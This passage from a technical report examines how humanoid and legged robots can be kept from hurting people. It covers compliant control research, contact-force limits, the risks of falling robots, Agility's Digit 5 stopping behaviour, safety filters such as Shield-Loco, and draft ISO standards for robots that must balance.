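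r = exp(−Σ ||F_j| − f*_j|/β),

where F_j is the force along each of three axes, f*_j is the target force for that axis, and β sets the sensitivity. The weight on this reward is the average of exp(−f*_j/F_s) over the three axes, with F_s a constant, and the ordinary task reward gets the remainder. With a target of zero, the task reward therefore disappears completely during the pull and returns afterwards.

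The target also affects how much force it takes to stop the robot. In demonstrations on a real G1, a policy with a higher target needed a stronger pull before it stopped walking forward and stepped in place. Li and colleagues don't report the force in newtons, so it isn't clear whether a child or a frail adult could stop the robot. The target is part of the training reward and isn't listed as a policy input, so changing it probably requires training another policy.

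CompliantBot returns to its task once the force ends, which Li and colleagues count as a success. But if a person pushes the robot away and then lets go, the robot could walk into them again. The policy has no information about its surroundings or the purpose of a contact, so the navigation layer would have to cancel the command.

### GentleHumanoid's springs and thresholds

Both of those methods make a walking robot give way, whereas GentleHumanoid is mainly about the arms. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a G1 to follow recorded human movements, such as a hug, while limiting the force at its shoulders, elbows and hands. In a simplified model of the arms, a virtual spring and damper pull each of these points towards its place in the movement:

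f_drive = K_p(x_target − x) + K_d(v_target − v).

A second virtual spring represents the person. Its far end either stays where contact began, to simulate the robot pressing against someone, or moves to a position taken from human motion data, to simulate someone guiding the robot's arm. The spring's stiffness varies from 5 to 250 N/m. Training rewards the policy for moving as this model predicts.

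Without a limit, the driving force would keep growing as the arm fell further behind its target. With a stiffness of 100 N/m, a hand that someone holds 30 cm from its target would push with 30 N. GentleHumanoid scales the driving force down to a threshold whenever it exceeds that threshold. The threshold varies between 5 and 15 N in training, and the user can set it on the real robot.

The threshold is a training goal and cannot guarantee a maximum force. A separate penalty for unsafe force applies only when the force exceeds the threshold by more than 10 N, so with a 10 N threshold it starts at 20 N. On the real robot, Lu and colleagues saw occasional overshoots of 1 to 3 N.

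Researchers pushed the robot's wrist with a handheld force gauge. Moving the arm took a peak of 24.59 N under a policy trained without outside forces and 51.14 N under one trained with forces of up to 30 N on the hands. With GentleHumanoid set to 10 N, the arm gave way at around that force in different postures. The higher peak for the policy trained with forces fits the finding that such training can make a robot stiffer. The order reversed in a simulated attempt to break free from a hug, where the force at the hand was more than 20 N for the policy trained without forces and more than 13 N for the one trained with them. GentleHumanoid settled at about 10 N.

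Lu and colleagues put pads with 40 pressure sensors around a mannequin's waist and had the robot hug it, first correctly aligned and then deliberately misaligned. With the threshold at 10 N, GentleHumanoid kept the forces bounded and stable in both cases. The other two policies produced higher and less predictable forces or failed to hold the hug. The paper presents these results as pressure maps and force curves, without a table of peak values.

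Misalignment is a good test because real people do not stand exactly where a robot expects them. However, each sensor had an effective area of only 6 by 6 mm, so all 40 covered about 14 cm² and could have missed a hard contact in the gaps between them. The mannequin also could not squirm or try to pull away, as a person might. The hug tests provide little evidence about a robot that walks into someone, since the robot's chest or knee would probably make contact first.

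### Measuring contact and the published limits

The most widely used limits on contact force and pressure come from industrial robot arms that work beside people without a fence. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists limits that also appear in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. For each body region, a robot has to meet limits on both force and pressure (force divided by contact area). Both are needed because a robot's padded forearm may push hard enough to hurt deeper tissue while causing little pressure, and a narrow edge can cause pain with little force.

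| Body region | Force limit, clamped | Force limit, free impact | Pressure limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No increase | 110–130 N/cm² |
| Face | 65 N | No increase | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 160–210 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
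| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² |

Clamped contact traps part of the body between the robot and something else, such as a wall. In a free impact the body can recoil, so the force peaks and drops quickly. Under ISO/TS 15066, contact counts as sustained after half a second. The force and pressure limits for free impacts are twice those for clamped contact, except for the head and face, and DGUV wants designers to rule out contact with the head. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) struck pig feet 720 times with edged objects. They found that injuries required more than twice the mass and speed when the foot could swing away than in their earlier tests with the foot held in place.

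To check a robot, a tester makes it hit a fixed device with a spring as stiff as the relevant body region, for example 25 N/mm for the chest. A force sensor takes at least 1,000 readings a second to catch the peak, and another sensor maps the pressure. The tester compares the first peak to the limit for free impact, and the force that remains afterward to the limit for clamping.

The same spring gives a rough estimate of the peak force when a walking robot bumps into someone. If all the energy available for deformation goes into a spring of stiffness k, then

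F = v·√(k·mM/(m + M)),

where m and M are the masses of the robot and the person. For a 35 kg G1 walking into the chest of a 75 kg adult at 1 m/s, this gives about 770 N, far above the limit of 280 N. The robot would have to slow to 0.36 m/s to meet it. The formula treats the robot as rigid and so tends to overestimate. For a 60 kg wheeled robot hitting a 15 kg child dummy in the chest at 3.1 m/s, it predicts 1,700 N, whereas Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, measured 1,260 N.

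In the G1 example, the force peaks about 50 milliseconds after contact. A policy that acts 50 times a second can issue only two or three new commands before then, so even a compliant one can do little about that peak. Lower speed and soft covers do more to reduce it. In a model by Paez-Granados and Billard, a rubber surface cut peak head acceleration by up to 82 per cent. Compliant control mainly reduces the force that follows the peak, which matters most when the person has their back to a wall.

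The stiffest arm in the GentleHumanoid tests reached 51 N, well below DGUV's limits, but the gauge measured a slow push on the wrist. If the friction coefficient under its feet is 0.6, a 35 kg robot that leans into someone with its whole body could push with about 200 N, which is above the limit for a clamped chest. Walking the robot into a fixed measuring device and leaving the velocity command on would test this directly.

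The limits are uncertain. DGUV set each pressure limit at the third quartile of the pain thresholds of 100 volunteers, so about three-quarters of them began to feel pain at or below it. The force limits came from a literature review. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below those limits. A draft technical report, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), proposes much lower limits for any part of the body up to the shoulders. It allows 43 N for sustained contact that occurs at most once a day and 22 N for more frequent contact. The 51 N arm would exceed both draft limits if it sustained that force, while GentleHumanoid at 10 N would meet them. The draft went back to committee in February 2026.

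### Children and falling robots

None of these limits settles what is safe for a child. DGUV's guidance covers industrial systems and excludes service and household robots, and the ISO draft focuses on adults and excludes contact above the shoulders. The pendulum that Behrens and Pliske used for impact tests could reach every body part only on people between 1.65 and 2.10 metres tall.

A person's height alone changes which force limit applies, because the same robot part hits taller and shorter people in different places. Paez-Granados and Billard's robot struck their child dummy, which represents a three- to five-year-old, in the chest, 57 cm above the floor. That is around knee height on a tall adult, and DGUV allows 440 N at the knee in a free impact, compared with 280 N at an adult's chest. A robot arm at the height of an adult's waist, or a swinging hand like the one that hit a boy in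 Shaanxi, may be level with a small child's face.

In the crash tests at 3.1 m/s, the child dummy's estimated risk of serious chest injury was 32 per cent with the 60 kg robot and 51 per cent with a 133 kg version. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, the tests showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest from the impact itself. But in 7 of 14 child trials, hitting the ground afterwards carried a risk of serious head injury above 50 per cent, and the robot's speed made little difference. The ISO draft explicitly excludes injuries from falling after contact. DGUV says a robot must not knock the operator over, but force and pressure readings alone don't show whether it will.

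These limits were not meant to cover a falling robot. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) padded a 42 kg humanoid with a material that stiffens on impact. If a robot of that mass came to rest on someone's chest, it would press down with about 410 N, almost three times the clamped limit. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by half a metre releases about 200 joules, ten times its kinetic energy at 1 m/s. In a laboratory test, 12 mm of the padding cut the peak force of a 5 kg weight falling 1 metre onto a hard sensor from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. The force on a person would be lower because a human body is softer than the sensor, but padding does not reduce the force from a robot resting on someone.

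### Whether a robot that yields falls more easily

If yielding made the robot more likely to fall, it could replace a mild injury with a serious one. Leng and colleagues tested this in simulation by pushing the robot in random directions for one second in every five. The table shows how many of 20 trials ended without a fall.

| Policy | 30 N | 40 N | 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 9 | 0 |
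| Adjustable, all weight on tracking | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| Adjustable, equal weights | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Adjustable, all weight on compliance | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The yielding robot fell less often than the ordinary one. The adjustable policy also did better when it was set entirely to tracking, so yielding at the moment of the push cannot fully explain the difference. Training for both tracking and yielding seems to have made the robot steadier in general.

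There is a physical reason why giving way can help. A robot of mass m standing upright can resist a steady horizontal force F at height h only while

F·h ≤ m·g·ℓ,

where g is gravitational acceleration and ℓ is how far its feet extend in the direction of the push. For a 35 kg robot pushed 1 metre above the ground, with 10 cm of foot behind its centre of mass, the limit is 34 N. Beyond that it has to step back or lean into the push. A robot that leans into a person may topple towards them when they move away.

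Tests on a heavier robot gave similar results. In *CompliantWBC*, Do, Trinh and colleagues (2026) pushed a simulated 70 kg humanoid and found that a stiff controller succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 91 to 98 per cent for compliant ones. Without pushes, however, the most successful controller followed its intended movements less precisely, with about twice the stiff controller's tracking error.

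Other designs do show a conflict between compliance and steadiness. When Li and colleagues added a compliance layer to a conventional walking controller, it completed 50 per cent of trials under a 10 N pull, down from 75 per cent. In their tests of robots copying human movements, an earlier method called SoftMimic yielded the furthest under constant pulls, moving 21.7 cm, but completed only 91 per cent of trials. CompliantBot moved 18.8 cm and completed 99.8 per cent. Developers therefore can't assume that a more compliant robot will be more or less steady, and should measure both falls and contact forces under the same pushes.

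These results apply to standing, walking and copying recorded movements on mostly clear ground. They may not hold for a sprinting robot, whose joints are already near their torque limits. Yielding also takes space, so a robot that steps back when pushed poses the same risk to people behind it as REBot does when it jumps backward.

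## Digit 5: stopping a robot that must balance

The simplest way to keep a robot from hurting someone is to stop it before it reaches them. When an emergency stop cuts power to an arm bolted to a factory floor, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. A legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls, perhaps onto someone nearby. Agility Robotics, an American company that supplies humanoid robots to warehouses and factories, announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. It wants the robot to work near staff without a fence, so it has to solve this problem.

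### What counts as a safe state

A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine has come to rest. The previous Digit already had a category 1 stop, which let it stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

Brakes alone would not keep a walking robot upright. If a robot moving at speed v locks all its joints at once, it tips forward over its toes like a plank. It stays up only if it has too little energy to lift its centre of mass over them:

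v ≤ ℓ·√(g/h),

where ℓ is how far the foot extends ahead of the centre of mass, h is the height of that centre, and g is gravitational acceleration. With 15 cm of foot and a height of 1 metre, the limit is 0.47 m/s, about half the speed of a slow walk. A load lowers it further. Digit 5 can lift 22.7 kg, and holding that weight 40 cm in front of its centre of mass would move the combined centre 6 cm forward and reduce the limit to 0.28 m/s. Above these speeds, the robot has to take at least one more step.

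A fall would be dangerous. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, about three times as much as the humanoid in the padding tests. If Digit came to rest on someone's chest, it would press down with almost 1,300 N, about nine times DGUV's limit for a clamped chest.

A safe state is one in which the machine can remain without hurting anyone, even if its power or software then fails. A dynamically stable robot stays upright only through continuous active control, so standing still is not a safe state for it. It can reach one by sitting or kneeling on a wide base, provided that its load is secure and nobody is trapped under it, but it needs working motors, sensors and balance software until it gets there. A robot on a wide wheeled base usually avoids this problem, which is one reason legged humanoids are a bigger risk near people, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*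 (2026) notes.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall if communication failed. It later put a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, on board to intervene when the main software made a bad decision, and added the category 1 stop, which works even if the robot loses contact. Agility still considered these measures insufficient to protect people and kept its robots behind barriers.

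### What Digit 5 does when it detects a person

Digit 5 uses several kinds of sensors, including cameras, to detect people. AI models process the readings on an onboard Nvidia computer, the IGX Thor. According to Agility's press release, quoted by Pearl (2026) in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, the robot responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, said the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

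*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company's promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The robot can also move out of someone's way or stand still while they pass. Presumably it steers around people who are far away and sits when someone appears close by, but neither writer reports the distances or speeds that trigger each response. The robot also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves.

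A separate safety controller can intervene if the main software does not respond correctly. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, said this system works without a cloud connection (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that FORT Robotics is contributing a handheld stop device and sensing from outside the robot. Sensors mounted in the building could detect a person behind a corner before the robot's cameras can.

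Agility calls its goal cooperative safety, which *Built for the Real World* defines as working in the same space as people "at a safe distance" without barriers. This goal is narrower than safe contact, and the force limits for robots that touch people would matter mainly when the system failed.

### What independent evidence exists

Almost everything known about how Digit 5 responds to people comes from Agility. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, said of cooperative safety, "It's a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it." But in November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development objective. The later description is more credible because customers don't yet have the robot.

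The best-known test result is for an earlier version of Digit. In November 2025, Agility Robotics announced that this version had passed an "OSHA-recognized" field inspection. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) explains that OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, recognises the testing laboratory, which inspected the robot at a customer's site. The robot could not detect people and worked in a segregated area, so the inspection provides no evidence that Digit 5 will stop for anyone.

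Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, which provide useful evidence about wear, falls and software faults. But earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so they almost never had to avoid a person in that time.

Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (2026), an automated news summary, reports Agility's claim that in one test, Digit 5 took a corrective step and kept hold of its load when the company suddenly pulled the floor from under the robot. This is relevant to balance during a stop, but the summary doesn't give the number of trials, and the test did not involve detecting a person.

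Le Fil Robotique also reports that Agility is aiming for CE marking, which it needs to sell the robot in the European Union. NVIDIA says that several certification bodies recognise its inspection laboratory for AI systems as part of their own process, but that recognition does not certify Digit 5. None of these sources reports that the new robot's ability to detect people has been certified, or gives a measured rate of missed detections.

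Agility plans to give some customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to make it generally available at the end of that year. It had earlier planned for the first customers to receive the robot in December 2026. The logistics company GXO will start using Digit 4 at two more sites in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 when it becomes available.

### The case for a separate override

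A learned policy contains too many numbers for anyone to check by reading them, and no practical set of tests can cover every situation. If a simpler override can always stop the robot safely, engineers don't have to prove that the policy is safe. They can concentrate on the override, whose rule might be as simple as "if a person is within 3 metres, stop".

Testing the policy and the override separately could greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the policy creates a dangerous situation in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with people, and the override fails in at most 1 in 100 of those situations. The combined rate is then at most 1 in 100,000. Ruling out a higher rate by testing the whole robot would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, at 95 per cent confidence. Testing the parts separately takes 2,995 runs for the policy and 299 for the override, although confidence in the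 combined result may be only 90 per cent.

The 299 runs must start from the dangerous situations that the policy creates, because the override may be less reliable there. A slippery floor can make the robot lose its footing and also disrupt the controlled stop. Glare can hide a person from both the navigation software and the safety system if they share cameras. If the override failed in half of these situations instead of 1 in 100, the combined rate would be 50 times higher.

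The override may also depend on the software it supervises. A safety controller can command a stop, but some software has to place the robot's feet and keep it balanced until it sits down. *Built for the Real World* does not explain which software does this. If it is the main walking controller, a bug there could mean that the safety computer can only let the robot continue or cut the power and let it fall. Agility combines conventional control with learned policies, so it could keep a simpler balancing controller in reserve. Agile But Safe has a recovery policy for a similar purpose, but that policy is also learned and would need testing too.

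### Whether the override works every time

The argument assumes that the robot detects the person. A conventional safety scanner reacts to anything that enters a zone, without having to recognise it. Cooperative safety, as Johnson describes it, requires the robot to distinguish a human from a stone pillar, which is much harder to test. A robot that stopped for every unexpected object would be easier to certify, but it might spend much of its shift stopped for harmless objects such as pallets.

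Agility acknowledges the difficulty. *Built for the Real World* commits the company to measuring how often its AI models fail, identifying the causes, and checking deployed robots for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. These plans are sensible, but their results will matter more than the promotional video. If a robot meets people 200 times a day and its sensors miss 1 person in 1,000, it misses someone every five days on average. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, has spoken of warehouses with 150 robots. At the same rate, a fleet of that size would miss 30 people a day. Most would probably not get hurt, because they would walk past or step aside.

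The robot also has to finish stopping in time. The stopping-distance formula gives about 0.3 metres for a robot walking at 1 m/s, with a 0.2-second delay and braking of 4 m/s². A walking robot may have to finish a step first. Agility's actual times are unknown, so the table uses assumed times of 0.5 seconds to finish the step and another 2 seconds to sit down after the robot has stopped. The person keeps walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s.

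| Response | Time to finish | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at once and stands | 0.45 s | 1.0 m |
| Finishes a step, then brakes and stands | 0.95 s | 2.2 m |
| Finishes a step, brakes, then sits | 2.95 s | 5.0 m |

A robot 1.81 metres tall can fall on someone within about that distance until it sits. To be seated before a person comes within 1.8 metres, it would have to react when they are almost 7 metres away. But a person who walks round a corner may first appear only 2 metres away. Sitting down at that point still reduces the height of a possible fall, but the robot is not in a safe state when the person is closest.

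The crouch must work from every phase of the gait. It is easiest with both feet on the ground and hardest on one leg, while turning, or with a heavy load. In simulations by Weng and colleagues, some two-legged robots fell when they had to slow down abruptly, which is a reason for caution. A video of a successful crouch from a slow walk is weak evidence that the robot can crouch safely from a turn with a full tote.

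Finally, the override itself must not hurt anyone. A robot that squats moves its knees forward or its hips backward, and could trap a foot or hit someone standing close behind. Someone following it may trip over a machine that was at eye level a moment earlier. Stopping in front of a forklift could cause a different collision. Frequent false alarms would also make the robot crouch more often, increasing the chance that a crouch goes wrong. Testing for these hazards requires placing dummies on all sides of the robot and counting unnecessary stops as well as missed ones.

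### Changing footsteps instead of stopping

A safety filter can sometimes avoid an emergency stop by correcting the robot's motion earlier. One established type is the control barrier function, a number b that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only motions for which

db/dt ≥ −α·b,

so the robot has to approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer. If b is the distance to a standing person minus 1 metre, and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 3 metres away but only 0.5 m/s from 1.5 metres. This would keep it outside the 1-metre limit if it could always slow down as required. A legged robot in mid-stride sometimes can't.

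Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead calculates in advance the states from which a collision is unavoidable. If each quantity can take ten values, a model with two position coordinates and a heading has 1,000 states. A full model of a quadruped with 12 joints has 36 quantities and 10³⁶ states, far too many to calculate. Both methods therefore usually rely on a simplified model that leaves out the legs.

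Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, simulate the whole body instead. Their filter works with a walking policy that takes desired foot positions as input and runs 50 times a second on a Unitree Go2. The policy is frozen, meaning that its training has finished and the filter does not change it. The filter works in four steps:

1. It simulates the policy following the planned footsteps, usually five of them.
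2. If it predicts no collision, it passes the plan on unchanged.
3. Otherwise it generates 512 variations, moves any foot target that is too close to an obstacle, and simulates each one.
4. It averages the variations, giving most weight to those with the highest scores, and repeats the search twice from the new average.

The score of a variation is

S = Σ γᵗ·(r_t − d_t − M·c_t) + γᴴ·V,

where r is the policy's ordinary reward, d penalises feet close to obstacles, and c is 1 if any part of the body hits something. M is a large number, so a collision outweighs almost any gain in reward. γ is slightly below 1 and reduces the weight of later steps, H is the number of steps simulated, and V is a network's estimate of what follows.

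### What Shield-Loco's tests found

In simulation, the Go2 crossed dense clutter that represented objects such as phones, packages and cables. Shirwatkar and colleagues compared their filter, Shield-Loco, with two older filters (a control barrier function and a Hamilton–Jacobi filter) and with no filter. Both older filters greatly reduced the number of unsafe plans. With Shield-Loco, the robot made less actual contact than with either older filter, and its intended footsteps changed less. The comparison somewhat favoured Shield-Loco because the older filters treated the robot as a simple vehicle without legs, which is a poor model for stepping over cables.

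Shield-Loco still left the robot in contact with obstacles for about 30 timesteps per episode. Most of this contact came from legs swinging between safe footholds and from extra steps the policy took. The filter sets where the feet land but has less control over the path they take. A swinging leg that touches a package may do no harm, but near a person it could kick an ankle.

More computation did not reliably help. The table shows the results for different numbers of search rounds in the version that made the smallest changes to the planned footsteps.

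| Search rounds | Time per plan | Unsafe plans | Timesteps in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

Six rounds produced better plans but more contact, because the robot kept moving during the calculation and each plan was out of date by the time it was ready. Shirwatkar and colleagues believe that this trade-off is fundamental to filters that plan while the robot moves. Counting only unsafe plans would have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

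All runs on a real Go2 succeeded, though the team does not say how many there were. The filter ran on an external computer connected to the robot by a cable.

There is much less evidence for moving obstacles. In one demonstration, the filter shifted the planned footsteps as a ball approached, but there is no collision rate for moving objects. The method assumes that the shape and position of every obstacle are known, and the team leaves uncertain sensor data to future work. The filter has no safety guarantee, and the team tested it only on a quadruped on flat ground.

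The robot's planner runs at 3 Hz, so the robot follows each plan for a third of a second until the next one arrives.

| Robot speed | Distance moved between plans | Gap closed if a person approaches at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.33 m | 0.8 m |
| 3.1 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| 10.5 m/s | 3.5 m | 4.0 m |

The delay can double if a person appears just after the planner starts calculating a plan, since only the next plan can account for them. At 1 m/s, the robot and the person could then close a gap of 1.6 metres before the footsteps change. The filter keeps foot targets 8 cm away from obstacles, and a walking person covers that distance in about 0.06 seconds. A faster planner would reduce the problem, but the contacts in the Spot tests by MacLin and colleagues suggest that it would also need to predict where people are going.

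Shield-Loco is therefore not a replacement for a fast, separate stop near people. It also lacks the simplicity that the case for an override requires, since it depends on a physics simulator, a graphics card and a second learned network. It could be more useful for checking whether a stop is possible. Before each step, a filter could simulate the robot crouching from that stride and reject the step if the robot would fall. Related methods, known as model predictive shielding, already simulate an action and switch to a recovery controller if they predict danger. A 3 Hz planner would have time for only one or two such checks per step on a humanoid that takes two steps a second.

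## ISO 25785-1 and the rules that apply to legged robots

No published standard or law specifies how often Digit 5, or any other legged robot, must succeed in stopping for a person. Companies usually follow standards by choice, often because customers or insurers ask for them. A law binds everyone who sells or uses the machine, but safety law tends to set a goal and leave the technical detail to standards. In late 2026, the first international standard for robots that must balance was still a draft.

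### A draft standard for robots that must balance

ISO 25785-1 is a draft safety standard for industrial mobile robots that rely on active control to stay stable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes its scope in *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. When BSI, the British standards body, invited comments on the original proposal in *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, it said that companies were already using these robots and that no ISO safety standard for them existed or was in development.

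The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may walk on two or four legs or balance on wheels, and may have arms. The draft covers significant hazards from intended use and from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It applies only in an industrial environment, which ISO defines as a workplace "where the public is excluded or restricted from access".

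The same robot can therefore move in and out of the standard's scope during a shift. A humanoid that restocks a supermarket would be covered in the stockroom but not on the shop floor, where it might meet a child. Use in streets, homes and shows is also out of scope. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. The table applies these limits to robots from earlier cases.

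| Robot | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 in a warehouse | Yes | Balances actively in a workplace closed to the public |
| H1 in the 2025 Beijing race | No | An operator steered it |
| Robot that kicked a girl in Xiangyang | No | Children were visiting the museum |
| Robot that kicked a boy in Urumqi | No | The amusement park was open to the public |
| Go2-W in Tsukuba | No | It used public walkways |

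The standard would therefore not have applied to any of the robots that hit people in the incidents in the table. It would apply to a factory robot that an operator sometimes takes over, because the robot is not controlled only by the operator.

*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says development started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. This suggests the standard will be published around the middle of 2028. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. It still needs an ISO-wide vote and final approval. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available at the end of 2027, about six months before the standard is due. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, will follow separately.

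Novanta adds that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. This flexibility makes sense for balance, since one robot may sit down when a person approaches and another may step aside. But an outcome without a number or a test method is hard to enforce. Two manufacturers could both state that their robots stop for people, even if one ran 3,000 trials and the other ran ten.

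The project for a European version, prEN ISO 25785-1, began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. DIN, the German standards body, started the German version on 2 March. If the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

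### Where the existing standards stop

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, which are mostly arms fixed in place. According to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, the revision added new robot classes with matching test methods and requirements for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It also incorporated the guidance on contact between people and robot arms. BSI notes that the standard does not address the risks of a robot that moves around.

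ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses, and excludes robots with actively controlled stability. The exclusion is unfortunate because the standard includes a simple test of whether a machine detects people. The tester places two cylinders in the truck's path. One is 70 mm in diameter and stands 40 cm tall, roughly like a lower leg. The other is 20 cm in diameter and lies on the floor like a fallen person. Some of the robots in earlier sections would probably have trouble detecting them. At distances beyond about 45 cm, the upright cylinder could fit between two of Agile But Safe's distance rays. REASAN's lidar missed an obstacle 30 cm high, so it would presumably miss the lying cylinder too.

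ISO is also drafting a standard for other industrial mobile robots, but it leaves balancing robots to ISO 25785-1.

ISO 13482 applies to robots in shops and homes. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and ISO's revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the scope to personal and commercial service robots. In June 2026, the revision was a final draft awaiting approval. It excludes industrial and medical robots. A 2024 draft listed in iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2024) has no requirements for service robots in road traffic, so the standard could cover a delivery robot inside a shop without setting requirements for crossing the street outside.

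Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision in *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026). Lee says it addresses hazards, risk assessment and use scenarios but doesn't set limits or propose test methods. ISO's summary mentions requirements based on physical contact between people and robots, but without a common test, a buyer could not compare how two robots meet them.

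For pavements, the nearest document is ISO/TR 4448-1, a technical report meant to help governments write their own rules. It explicitly includes legged robots and introduces a "shy distance", the minimum gap a robot should try to keep from bystanders who are not paying attention to it. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was still a working draft, could eventually help with robots that move in and out of a stockroom, because it drafts requirements common to industrial and service robots.

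### What the IEEE study group found missing

The most detailed account of these gaps comes from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, which worked for 18 months under Aaron Prather of ASTM International (*The Future of Humanoid Standards*). Its report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), identifies stability as the main obstacle to using humanoids near people. There were no agreed measures of stability for robots that balance actively, and no standard tests of stability under realistic tasks and disturbances.

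Researchers do have candidate measures. One is the capture point, the place where a robot would have to put its foot to come to a halt. In a simple model it lies ahead of the centre of mass by

v·√(h/g),

where v is the robot's speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. The margin of stability is the distance from this point to the edge of the area supported by the feet. With a centre of mass 1 metre high and 15 cm of foot in front of it, the margin is about +5 cm at 0.3 m/s and −17 cm at 1 m/s.

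A negative margin means only that the robot must take another step. A robot walking normally at 1 m/s has a negative margin for much of each stride, so a standard could not simply require a positive one. Prather and Keller recognise that most existing measures describe a single instant, and the study group wants measures that also predict whether the planned motion will keep the robot upright.

Functional safety standards have a related gap. They grade a safety function by how often it fails dangerously, which works well for a relay or a brake, but a camera and its software can work exactly as designed and still fail to recognise someone. ISO 10218 requires the most important safety functions of an industrial robot to reach performance level d, which corresponds to between 1 and 10 dangerous failures in 10 million hours. The robot in the earlier example missed someone every five days, or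 every 100 hours if it worked 20 hours a day. That is 10,000 times the highest failure rate allowed at level d, although nothing has broken and most of the people missed would come to no harm.

Car makers use a separate standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise without a malfunction, and the study group recommends a similar approach for humanoids. It also criticizes current requirements for collaborative robots to identify nearby people because they don't set a target success rate. This is probably the most important gap the report identifies for bystanders.

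The group offers six example tests for a humanoid that moves loads in a factory:

- standing still while someone pushes or pulls it;
- walking over different ground and around obstacles;
- carrying loads;
- handling objects;
- recovering from a fall;
- keeping its balance during physical contact with a person.

None of the six example tests measures whether the robot stops for a pedestrian in its path. The walking test counts stumbles and falls, and the test with a person concerns tasks such as handing over an object. A robot could therefore pass all six and still walk into someone. The group does call elsewhere for robots that react before an impact, so the gap is in its examples, not its aims. The emphasis on balance is understandable, because a robot that falls whenever it brakes cannot stop safely.

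Its safety chapter outlines one response to an approaching person, in which the robot would stand almost motionless with both feet on the ground whenever someone came near the area it could fall into. The radius of that area might equal the robot's height, which is 1.8 metres for Digit 5. With the times assumed in the previous section, a person walking towards the robot covers 2.2 metres while it finishes a step and comes to a stand, so the robot would have to react when the person was about 4 metres away. The group presents the idea as an illustration, and a standard based on it would have to add the stopping distance to the radius of the fall zone.

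The report also proposes levels for what a robot does after an emergency stop or a fault. At level 0 it loses power. At level 2 it curls up wherever it is, and at level 3 it first checks its surroundings and chooses a safe way to stop. A level 4 robot always moves so that a sudden loss of power would not endanger anyone nearby. A buyer could use such a scale to ask whether a robot accounts for a person standing behind it when it crouches.

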